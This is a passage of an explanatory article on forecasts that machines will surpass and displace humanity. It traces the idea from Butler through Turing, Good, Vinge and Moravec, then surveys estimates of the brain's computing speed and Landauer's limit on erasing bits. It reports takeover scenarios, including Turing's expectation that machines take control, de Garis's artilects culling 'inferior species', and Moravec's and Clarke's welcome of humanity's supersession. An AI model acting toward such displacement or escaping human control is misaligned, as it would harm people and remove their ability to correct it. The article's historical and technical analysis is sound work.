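# Forecasts that machine intelligence will surpass and displace humanity

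## What the forecast claims and where it came from

In June 1989, the artificial-intelligence researcher Hugo de Garis predicted in *What If AI Succeeds?* that one question would dominate global politics in the twenty-first century: "Who or what is to be the dominant species on this planet?" De Garis, who later headed a "Brain Builder Group" at a laboratory in Kyoto, thought humanity might face a rival he called the artilect (short for artificial intellect), a machine far more intelligent than any human. He asked for a world conference to debate the issue.

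Forecasts that machines will come to out-think people and then take over humanity's place on Earth date back to 1863, before the electronic computer. Since the 1970s, some authors have estimated how many operations a brain performs each second and how fast computing is getting cheaper, and used those estimates to predict the year in which a machine that matches the brain will go on sale. The forecast is a chain of separate claims from neuroscience, physics, computer science, economics and something closer to politics, and a reader can accept one of them and still have good reason to doubt the next.

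### The five claims

1. The human brain performs a finite amount of computing, and scientists can estimate roughly how much.
2. Physics leaves room for artificial hardware to do that much computing and then far more.
3. Enough computing yields intelligence, either by itself or because people will find the right programs once they have the machines.
4. Hardware of that power becomes affordable by a date that one can forecast.
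5. Machines more intelligent than people will displace them.

Even if neuroscientists settled the estimate of the brain's computing speed, engineers would have a target but no assurance of exceeding it. The brain shows that physics allows three pounds of matter to compute at that speed, but the forecast requires that far faster devices be possible and that someone know how to manufacture them.

Fast hardware may also arrive without any mind to run on it. Alan Turing, the mathematician who had set out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, guessed in a BBC radio talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, that imitating a brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the computer at Manchester, and a programme that nobody yet knew how to write. He compared the job to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, without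 enough paper or any idea what to write. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described how progress might stall for good at this point, leaving the world with very powerful hardware that would never "wake up". This could happen, he supposed, if single neurons do far more computing than most people think, or if the philosophical objections to machine minds are right.

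Machine intelligence might be possible but too expensive to build. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford's artificial-intelligence laboratory, estimated that 10,000 of the large scientific computers then on sale, running together under the right program, should be as intelligent as a human. He badly wanted such a machine, but at $10 million per computer it would have cost $100 billion, which he called "an offer easily refused".

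A cheap, highly intelligent machine might do as people tell it. De Garis conceded this in a companion essay, *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), writing that people would build machines that show obvious signs of real intelligence and "remain totally obedient". He worried instead about machines that experiment on their own structure and keep whatever works, so their builders cannot foresee what attitudes they will end up with.

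Someone who gives each of the five claims an 80 per cent chance, granting all the earlier ones, should give the whole chain about a 33 per cent chance, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. Refuting one claim would remove a reason to believe the forecast but would not show that it is false, because the chain is only one route to the conclusion. John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford laboratory, held that existing computers already lacked only the right programs, as Moravec (1998) recalled. If McCarthy was right, machines might surpass people even if the brain estimate is badly wrong.

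### What "displacement" means

Authors who agree that machines will displace people often predict different outcomes. The mildest is economic, in which machines do the work and most people can no longer sell their labor. Vinge expected this to begin early, with automation taking higher and higher-level jobs until only a shrinking elite did truly productive work. A more severe outcome is loss of control, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but machines make the important decisions and people can no longer reverse them. The most severe is human extinction.

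None of these entails the others. A population that lives on dividends from automated factories has lost its economic role, but it may still elect governments and be able to switch the factories off. Samuel Butler, the earliest of these authors, predicted loss of control and expressly ruled out extinction. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863) he wrote that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably be better off for it. De Garis raised the possibility of extinction. He wrote that after the artilects had rebuilt themselves often enough, their "moral circuits" might change, and that in a shortage of materials they might decide to lighten the "ecological load" by removing the hungriest of the inferior species. Vinge listed physical extinction as one of several outcomes and remarked that it might not be the scariest. Some passages are hard to classify.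 In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec foresaw humanity swept aside by cultural change, "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but denied that this meant oblivion.

An argument that machines will probably displace humanity doesn't show whether that would be good, and a person could favor displacement without expecting it to happen. Forecasters have also disagreed about whether to welcome it. Butler forecast the rule of the machines and called for their destruction, while Moravec forecast something similar and argued for helping it along. De Garis expected humanity to split over the question into "Cosmists", who would let the artilects evolve freely, and "Terras" (later "Terrans"), who would resist at any cost.

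### FLOP/s, MIPS and Moore's law

The numerical versions of the forecast use two units of speed. One is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A computer stores a floating-point number much like scientific notation, as a string of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. One operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on two such numbers. A machine that does a million billion of these each second runs at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s.

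MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, is the older unit and the one Moravec came to use for his estimates. An instruction is an elementary step that a processor can take, such as adding two numbers, fetching one from memory, comparing a pair, or jumping to another part of the program. By Moravec's account, the PDP-10, a computer common in artificial-intelligence laboratories of the 1970s, ran at about 1 MIPS. A CDC Cyber 176, which ran one of the stronger chess programs of the day, reached 14 MIPS. There is no fixed conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s, because one machine's instruction may do much more work than another's, and many instructions involve no floating-point arithmetic. This alone makes comparisons across several decades of hardware rough.

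Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who went on to co-found Intel, described the trend in 1965 with a doubling every year, and lengthened the period to two years in 1975. If a chip holds $N_0$ transistors today, the law gives

$$N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/2}$$

after $t$ years, or about 32 times as many after ten years and about 1,000 times as many after twenty. It is a record of what one industry managed to do, and nothing in physics obliges the next doubling to happen. It also counts transistors, whereas the forecasts usually need the amount of computing that a dollar buys, which has followed a curve of its own.

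Small differences between such curves can shift a forecast by many years. Robert Jastrow, in *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, an essay for TIME from the late 1970s, said that computer power had grown tenfold every eight years since 1946. Moravec, in 1978, wrote that the cost of computing was falling tenfold every five years, and he thought that a factor of a million separated the PDP-10 from a human brain. Closing that gap takes 48 years at Jastrow's rate and 30 at Moravec's. The size of the gap matters just as much. Vinge reported that some participants at a 1992 workshop put the largest computers within three powers of ten of the brain, while others suspected that single neurons had a much higher capacity, which could leave the machines ten powers of ten short. At Moravec's rate, the larger gap would take 35 years longer to close.

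### From Butler to Kurzweil

Samuel Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter under the name "Cellarius" on 13 June 1863. The letter applied the theory in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machines. Butler argued that machines had advanced in a short time from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*, while animals and plants had hardly changed. He thought usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. Engineers, he wrote, were giving machines ever more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would one day serve machines as intellect has served humanity.

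Butler saw that reproduction was the weak point in his argument. Machines needed people to build, feed and mend them, so if mankind died out the machines would be as badly off or worse. He accepted that this dependence might end, in a manner "we are hardly yet able to conceive". It is hard to judge how much of the letter he meant. It closes with a demand for "war to the death" against every machine, yet two years later he wrote to the same paper describing machines as extensions of the human body. In 1872 he worked the idea into three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon*.

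Turing adopted Butler's conclusion and gave a reason to think it possible. In his May 1951 broadcast, he explained that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed, and a suitable programme, it can imitate any other calculating machine by working out what that machine would print. So if a brain is a sort of machine, a digital computer can imitate it. Turing acknowledged that this argument rests on assumptions, above all that calculation can in principle predict a brain's behaviour. The physicist Arthur Eddington had denied this on quantum-mechanical grounds.

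In another radio talk of about the same date, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing discussed the consequences of thinking machines. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". He cited *Erewhon* on this point. The May broadcast is milder. In it, Turing thought that even if people stayed in control, for example by cutting the machines' electricity whenever it mattered, they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species, a kind of loss that Butler had only touched on.

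*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by I. J. Good, specified how intelligent the machine had to be, which the two earlier men had not done. Good was a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In a passage that Vinge later reproduced, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and that it would be the last invention anyone need make, provided that it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Vinge saw no hope of meeting that condition, since such a machine would be no more humanity's tool than humans are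 the tools of rabbits.

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke was meanwhile among those retelling Butler's evolutionary story with more enthusiasm. He told the BBC's *Horizon* programme in 1964 that the most intelligent inhabitants of the future would be machines. He suspected that organic evolution had nearly run its course and that mechanical evolution would be thousands of times faster. People had superseded the Neanderthals, he argued, so they had little reason to object to being superseded themselves. *We should regard it as a privilege to be stepping stones* (TechRadar, 2026) reprints his remarks.

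Jastrow, who founded NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, gave the fullest version of the story. John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, expected people and computers to settle into a lasting symbiosis. Jastrow replied in his TIME essay that the partnership "will not last very long", because computers were improving exponentially while the human skull had stopped growing. He thought the next intelligent species would probably be made of silicon. He expected it to take about a million years to evolve, but in the same essay he predicted that computers would begin to match the brain in the 1990s. These timescales do not fit together, and he took the first from the fossil record and the second from the computer industry.

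In *The Enchanted Loom* (1981), Jastrow wrote that "mankind is destined to have a still more intelligent successor" because the history of life showed a trend towards intelligence. A palaeontologist who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in April 1982 answered that life is a branching bush in which insects and bacteria flourish without becoming more intelligent, and that in any case "computers do not breed", so biological history is no guide to how machines will develop. The objection seems right, and it also applies to Butler and Clarke, but it doesn't affect the computing argument. The reviewer found it quite conceivable that wit and insight require only a vast increase in the number and connections of circuits.

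In *Mind Children*, Moravec offered something like an answer to the problem that had troubled Butler. He argued that culture is what evolves, meaning the information people keep outside their genes, in libraries and now in computers. Culture still needs human beings to carry it, but on his account it will stop needing them once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Human DNA will then have lost the race to a new kind of competitor. This argument assumes machines that can run an entire industrial economy, which requires much more than the ability to think. Moravec also estimated the brain's computing power and used cost curves to turn what had been a parable into a forecast that could be proved wrong.

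De Garis made the subject political. He likened his colleagues to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom thought hard about what splitting the uranium atom would lead to. He argued that military rivals would each be afraid to stop, and that only some kind of world government could enforce a ban. Four years later, Vinge doubted that even frightened governments could enforce one, because any country that outlawed an advance in automation would ensure that someone else got it first. He also gave the transition its popular name, the Singularity, meaning a point beyond which existing models of the future stop working. He thought Good's runaway could lead to it, but so could computer networks, close links between people and computers, and improvements to the human brain, so the successors might include altered humans.

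By the end of the 1990s the idea had reached general readers. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would become cleverer than people and dominate them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines. John Casti reviewed Kurzweil's book and a new one by Moravec for *Nature* in *Exit Homo sapiens, stage left* (1999), which begins with the observation that about 99 per cent of all species that ever lived are now extinct.

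Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said humanity is in its "foothills". These remarks are about the pace of progress and leave open who ends up in charge. Critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dispute the idea of a sudden break and expect gradual improvements in reliability and usefulness.

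## How much computing a human brain does

Anyone who wants to predict when machines will reach human level needs an estimate of the brain's computing speed. Published estimates run from about $10^{12}$ to $10^{43}$ operations a second, though the forecasters mostly used figures between $10^{13}$ and $10^{16}$. If the cost of computing falls at the rate Moravec assumed in 1978, even that narrower, thousandfold range shifts the predicted date by fifteen years.

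### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec revised his own estimate twice, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). In 1974 he compared the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits and estimated roughly $10^{12}$ operations a second, a million times the speed of the PDP-10 he was using. For *Mind Children* he wanted a more careful estimate, and he started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. Physiologists understood the retina unusually well, and Moravec had spent years on robot vision programs that did some of the same work.

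The arithmetic is short. According to Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, the optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying a signal about edges or movement in one patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement. The retina seems to process about ten whole images a second, so matching it takes

$$10^6 \times 100 \times 10 = 10^9$$

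instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

In the 1988 book he scaled this up to the whole brain by the number of neurons (nerve cells) and got $10^{13}$ operations a second, which implies a factor of 10,000. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead. A human brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is about 100,000 times as large as a retina, so his estimate became 100 million MIPS, or $10^{14}$ instructions a second. He used the same figure for the retina both times. The estimate rose tenfold because he had decided that counting neurons was misleading, since those in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

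That decision is open to dispute. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected in 1998 that the two tissues differ too much in structure for volume to be a fair measure, and he preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that evolution could as easily have chosen two small neurons as one large one. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked through the alternatives. (His literature review credits the 1988 book with $10^{14}$, but Moravec's own account has $10^{13}$.)

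The retina figure itself is probably too low, since a retina does more than find edges and movement. It can anticipate where a moving object is going, respond when an expected flash fails to arrive, adapt to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, and damp down its signals during rapid eye movements. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the output of retinal cells directly, and these networks are far more expensive to run than Moravec's edge detectors. Maheswaranathan and colleagues built one in 2019 from recordings of salamander retinas. It would need about 22 billion FLOP/s to predict 2,500 ganglion cells (the cells whose fibres make up the optic nerve), or roughly $10^7$ per cell, where Moravec had allowed 1,000. From a 2017 network that Batty and colleagues trained on primate cells, Carlsmith got about $10^8$ per cell. With a million ganglion cells,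 that puts the whole retina at $10^{13}$ or $10^{14}$ FLOP/s. His figures for the brain then depend on what one scales by:

| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Moravec's retina ($10^9$) | Salamander network ($10^{13}$) | Primate network ($10^{14}$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass or volume | $4 \times 10^3$ to $10^5$ | $4 \times 10^{12}$ to $10^{14}$ | $4 \times 10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ | $4 \times 10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ |
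| Neurons | $10^3$ to $10^4$ | $10^{12}$ to $10^{13}$ | $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$ | $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ |
| Synapses | $10^5$ to $10^6$ | $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ | $10^{18}$ to $10^{19}$ | $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$ |
| Energy use | $4 \times 10^3$ | $4 \times 10^{12}$ | $4 \times 10^{16}$ | $4 \times 10^{17}$ |

Estimates based on this one well-studied organ therefore range from $10^{12}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOP/s. The high end looks inflated. The computation per cell depends heavily on how many cells share a network. With the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment, the salamander network needs around $2 \times 10^9$ FLOP/s per cell, some 200 times the figure behind the table. A program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do can process ten images a second with roughly $10^{10}$ FLOP/s. That is less than the salamander network needs, although the classifier takes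 in larger pictures and must do something like edge detection along the way.

The retina learns less than the rest of the brain, and signals run through it almost entirely in one direction, so a neuron in the cortex may well need more computing than one in the retina.

### Counting synapses

The more common approach is to count signals between neurons. A neuron signals by firing a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down its output fibre. The fibre ends in junctions with other neurons, called synapses, where the spike can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. If one spike arriving at one synapse counts as one operation, the brain's speed in operations per second is the number of neurons, times the number of synapses per neuron, times the average number of spikes each neuron fires per second.

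De Garis multiplied $10^{11}$ neurons by $10^4$ synapses each and 10 signals a second to get $10^{16}$ signals a second. Kurzweil also settled on about $10^{16}$ calculations a second as enough to reproduce what the brain does. He assumed a tenth of the synapses and twenty times the firing rate, so their agreement is partly luck. For a simulation detailed enough to capture an individual personality, he allowed 1,000 calculations for each spike at each synapse, which raised the figure to $10^{19}$.

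Carlsmith listed nine simple estimates of this type, ranging from about $10^{12}$ to $10^{17}$. They share a method and differ mainly in the synapse counts and firing rates, so they do not independently confirm one another, and a flaw in the method would undermine them all.

The assumed firing rates are mostly too high. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings from living animals usually find rates between 0.01 and 10, and electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that the energy supply of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can support an average of only 0.16 spikes a second per neuron, or 0.94 if every assumption is generous. At 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, a brain with $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses handles between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ synaptic spikes each second. Putting the same firing rates into de Garis's calculation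 cuts his answer from $10^{16}$ to between $10^{14}$ and $10^{15}$.

The simplest estimate counts one FLOP for each of those events, because a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount set by the strength of the synapse, and a computer can imitate that with one addition. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who designs brain-inspired circuits, counted at least 40 FLOPs, because the effect of a spike rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds and the shape of that curve might matter. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 to cover that and other complications, and so reached a range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

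Two further computing requirements fall in the same range. A simulation must compute whether each neuron fires. Synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one, but the simulation may have to do this for each neuron a thousand times a second or more. Eugene Izhikevich's simplified neuron takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, or about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s across $10^{11}$ neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOPs per tenth of a millisecond, or about $10^{17}$ FLOP/s for the same number of neurons.

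The computing needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what rule the brain uses to adjust its synapses. In artificial networks, the standard training method roughly doubles the computing needed to process each example. Several neuroscientists thought 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike at each synapse was a reasonable allowance for the brain.

The estimate depends on assuming that a synapse needs no computation while it is idle. Many brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With steps of one millisecond, $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses require $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ updates a second, so even the least demanding version of that simulation starts at the top of Carlsmith's range. He regarded the unnecessary updates as an engineering problem that better hardware could solve. That seems reasonable if a synapse's strength is fixed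 between spikes, but less safe if slow chemical changes at the synapse are part of the computation.

### Inside a single neuron

Most of the methods above treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs. But neurons receive most of their inputs along dendrites, branching extensions that can combine signals in complicated ways and fire spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from live rats, dendrites fired five to ten times as often as the cell body. If each branch computes separately, estimates based on counts of neurons and synapses may miss much of the brain's computing.

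Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of Anthropic, suggested a reason why the extra work should be modest. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them takes 1,000 FLOPs, and deciding whether the sum is large enough to fire takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each branch adds up its 100 inputs and makes its own 10-FLOP decision, and the cell body combines the ten results. The cell can then compute more interesting things, but the total rises only to 1,120 FLOPs. Because a tree cannot have more branch points than inputs, the increase can never exceed about elevenfold under these assumptions.

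The argument has a gap, which Carlsmith acknowledged. It compares the branches with a neuron that processes every input at every time step, whereas the estimates above count computation for inputs only when spikes arrive. If the branches still need computing at every step, adding 100 or 1,000 of them could multiply the estimated computation by about the same factor.

In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues found evidence that simulating dendrites takes a lot of computation. They trained a neural network to imitate a detailed computer model of one large cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond, and needed seven layers to do it well. Running that network takes about $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s, so running one for each of $10^{11}$ neurons would take $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s. When they removed the effects of NMDA receptors from the detailed model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.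 The complexity therefore seems to come from these receptors, which simple models of neurons leave out.

That is still far from establishing a figure of $10^{21}$ for the brain. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might well do the same job, and theirs imitated a computer model whose accuracy is uncertain. More generally, the computing needed to predict a thing is a poor measure of the computing it can do. Nobody can use a hurricane as a supercomputer, for example, even though predicting one takes a supercomputer. The same researchers proposed a better test, which is to teach a single living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figures, but Paul Christiano, another of the report's technical advisers, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

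Researchers also disagree about how much information one spike carries. A spike either happens or doesn't, which suggests one bit, but its timing may matter too. If a neuron fires once a second and the receiving cell can tell which of 1,000 one-millisecond slots the spike fell in, the spike carries about ten bits, since $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed five bits per signal and counted each bit as an operation, which contributed to his estimate of $10^{17}$ operations per second. Neuroscientists have not settled when the brain uses exact spike timings and when it uses only average firing rates.

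Even a firm figure for the number of bits flowing through neurons would not determine how much computing they do. A computer can work for years on a few hundred bits of input. Factoring one 800-bit number, for example, took about 900 years of processor time. Neurons show no sign of doing anything like that, and several experts took neurons' limited inputs and outputs as a hint that the computing in between is simple. This remains only a hint until someone can say how many operations a given flow of bits allows.

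### What the tissue does and what the task needs

Sandberg and Bostrom were asking a different question when they published a set of estimates for whole-brain emulation in 2008. An emulation copies a particular brain in enough detail to behave as the original would, and the cost depends on how fine the detail must be. Carlsmith lists these among their figures:

| What the emulation reproduces | FLOP/s |
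|---|---|
| Populations of neurons, treated as analog units | $10^{15}$ |
| A network of spiking neurons | $10^{18}$ |
| The chemistry of metabolism in the cells | $10^{25}$ |
| The states of protein complexes | $10^{27}$ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | $10^{43}$ |

These numbers are rough. For instance, the table gives $10^{18}$ for spiking neurons, but the method used elsewhere in it would multiply $10^{15}$ components by 10 FLOPs and 1,000 time steps to give $10^{19}$. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulation, participants mostly placed the necessary level somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism. The participants were not a random sample, and their range still spanned seven powers of ten.

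The forecast in this chain, though, only requires a machine to perform the tasks that brains perform, not to copy a brain. The computing needed to imitate a mechanism can be a very poor guide to the computing needed to do the same tasks. For example, Nvidia's V100 graphics processor has about $2 \times 10^{10}$ transistors switching about $10^9$ times a second. Someone who did not know how the chip worked, and allowed one FLOP for each transistor at each tick, would estimate its speed at $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP/s. It actually performs about $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

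Estimates based on simulating every neuron may overstate the computing needed to match a brain. Groups of thousands of neurons often vary together in ways that about ten variables can describe, perhaps because single neurons are unreliable and the brain averages over many of them. Digital hardware doesn't need that redundancy. But an estimate can also be too low if it is based on a description of the brain that leaves out something essential. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations, and computing power was not the main obstacle.

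Carlsmith compared his task to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying an old bridge across the same river. Counting the old bridge's bricks shows how many are enough, but not whether a better architect could manage with half. His main evidence was synapse counts and neuron models, which he checked in three other ways. One was to scale up from parts of the brain whose work a machine can already do, as Moravec had. He did this with the retina and with the visual cortex, using image classifiers as a stand-in for the cortex, and took the results as weak evidence that his range was not much too low. The comparison with classifiers is loose, because the visual cortex does more than classify pictures. When Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in the primary visual cortex of two monkeys, the image on display explained more than 15 per cent of the variation in firing for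 only about half of the neurons.

Physics also puts a ceiling on the brain's computing, provided that the brain works by operations that erase information. Erasing a bit takes at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at body temperature, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits a second. In 2016, Sandberg used a lower energy per bit and got about $2 \times 10^{22}$.

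The last check, which he discussed only briefly, was an estimate by the research group AI Impacts. The group estimated how much signal traffic passes between neurons and assumed that the brain needs as much calculation per unit of traffic as some existing computers do. This gave $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than $10^{21}$. These are his personal degrees of confidence. He trained in philosophy, the more than 30 experts he consulted may have leaned towards lower figures, and neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

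Moravec's $10^{14}$ is close to Carlsmith's estimate, although Moravec counted instructions and Carlsmith counted floating-point operations. This agreement is weak evidence for the retina method, which gives far higher estimates with newer models of the retina. But it does suggest that the forecasters of the 1980s and 1990s were not wildly optimistic about how much computing it would take to match a brain. De Garis and Kurzweil put the figure at $10^{16}$, which is more than Carlsmith thought likely to be necessary.

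### What a match in speed leaves out

A computer can perform more operations per second than all these middle estimates and still be unable to do what a brain does. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku ran at about $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's main range.

Memory is one reason. Moravec rightly rated brains by megabytes as well as MIPS. When Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of a human brain, storing the strengths of all the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much memory, so his program had to regenerate the brain's wiring at every time step.

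Moving data can be as hard as storing it. Processors sit idle when data does not reach them in time. A conventional computer keeps its memory apart from its processors, while a brain stores information in the same synapses that do the computing. For his figures, Carlsmith assumes enough memory and bandwidth to keep every processor busy. A machine with too little of either will need a higher rated speed to do the same work, and for some tasks no rated speed will be enough.

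A larger omission is learning. An estimate of the brain's speed covers only the computing needed to run a mind that already exists, and an adult brain has spent decades learning from experience. Carlsmith notes that ResNet-152, a machine vision network, uses about $10^{10}$ FLOPs to classify one image but took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as many. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about five million games of Go against itself in training, far more than any person could play in a lifetime.

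If a human brain runs at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, it performs about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations in its first twenty years. Training a machine to match an adult would take that much computing only if the machine learned as efficiently as a child and started from a state as good as a newborn's, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce.

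## The physical limits of computation

De Garis, in *The Artilect War* (2008), expected machines to far exceed the roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second that a human brain may perform. He described a hand-held device that would store one bit on each atom and process about $10^{40}$ bits per second. Whether such a device is physically possible depends on how much heat computation must release, how quickly matter can change from one state to another, how much information fits into a given space, and how long signals and heat take to cross that space.

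### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it destroys information. For each erased bit the heat is at least

$$E = kT \ln 2,$$

where $T$ is the absolute temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. At room temperature (300 K) this comes to about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules.

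The argument uses entropy, which measures how many states a system might be in. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of $k \ln 2$. Resetting it to 0 leaves only one possible state, so its entropy falls to zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least $k \ln 2$, which at temperature $T$ requires at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) gives a more mechanical version. The laws of motion never take two different past states to the same present state, so the information in the erased bit must move either to another part of the memory or into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

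If erasing information took no energy, there would be a way around the second law of thermodynamics. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny creature that watches the molecules of a gas and works a trapdoor so that the fast ones collect on one side. The difference in temperature could then drive an engine, apparently without any input of work. But the creature has to remember what it sees and eventually erase its memory, which by Landauer's principle releases enough heat to cancel the gain.

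Nobody tested the principle for half a century, because the heat from erasing one bit is too small to measure directly. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) explains that tests became possible when physicists found a way to calculate the heat using a particle's path and the forces acting on it. A group in Lyon published the first test in 2012, and Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) described it in detail in *Information and thermodynamics*.

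The researchers stored one bit in the position of a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, suspended in water. A laser beam switching between two points 10,000 times a second created two traps side by side. The bead stood for 0 in the left trap and 1 in the right. At full laser power, it would have taken about 3,000 seconds to hop between the traps by chance. To erase the bit, the researchers dimmed the laser until hopping took about 10 seconds, moved the water so that it dragged the bead to the left wherever it had started, and turned the laser up again. They repeated this a few hundred times at each setting. The average heat released approached $kT \ln 2$ as they slowed the erasure.

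The procedure left the bead in the correct trap no more than about 95 per cent of the time, since the bead could hop back while the laser was recovering. This affects the comparison because less reliable erasure has a lower minimum, about $0.49\,kT$ at 95 per cent success instead of $0.69\,kT$. The figure of $kT \ln 2$ also assumes that the two traps are the same size. An experiment with unequal traps, which *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews, erased a bit with less than this. That doesn't break the second law, because the bead's own entropy increases when it moves from a smaller trap to a larger one.

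Later tests used devices closer to real memories. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports energy losses that matched the limit to within two standard deviations. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) reports that erasing a memory cell of the kind used in ordinary computers released more heat on average than the limit at every setting tested. The cell starts out of balance with its surroundings, so its charge rushes out instead of draining slowly, which releases extra heat.

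Erasing near the limit takes time. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a tiny vibrating beam as a one-bit memory, which in earlier slow erasures had reached the limit to within 1 per cent. With their standard procedure, an erasure lasting $n$ vibrations costs about

$$kT\left(\ln 2 + \frac{4.2}{n}\right),$$

so ten vibrations cost about $1.1\,kT$ and a hundred cost about $0.74\,kT$. The formula fails when the erasure is too quick for heat to escape. The beam then warms up, and the standard procedure often leaves it in the wrong state. A neural network found a better procedure, which cut the work of a one-vibration erasure to a quarter.

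Cooling the memory lowers the Landauer limit but doesn't save energy overall. In September 2026, physicists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem published an estimate that a whirlpool of current in a superconducting film at 4.2 K could serve as a bit using about five times the Landauer limit in energy. They measured the losses while rocking the whirlpool back and forth, and used simulations to estimate the energy needed for erasure. One of the three reviewers opposed publication, according to TechRadar's *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*. The estimate excludes the energy used for refrigeration. Landauer's limit is 71 times lower at 4.2 K than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat, which cancels the saving.

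### Computing without erasing

The mathematician John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat. Landauer showed that this is true only of operations that lose information. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can be recovered from its output, and in principle it need not give off any heat. An AND gate loses information, because it returns 1 only if both its input bits are 1, and an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10.

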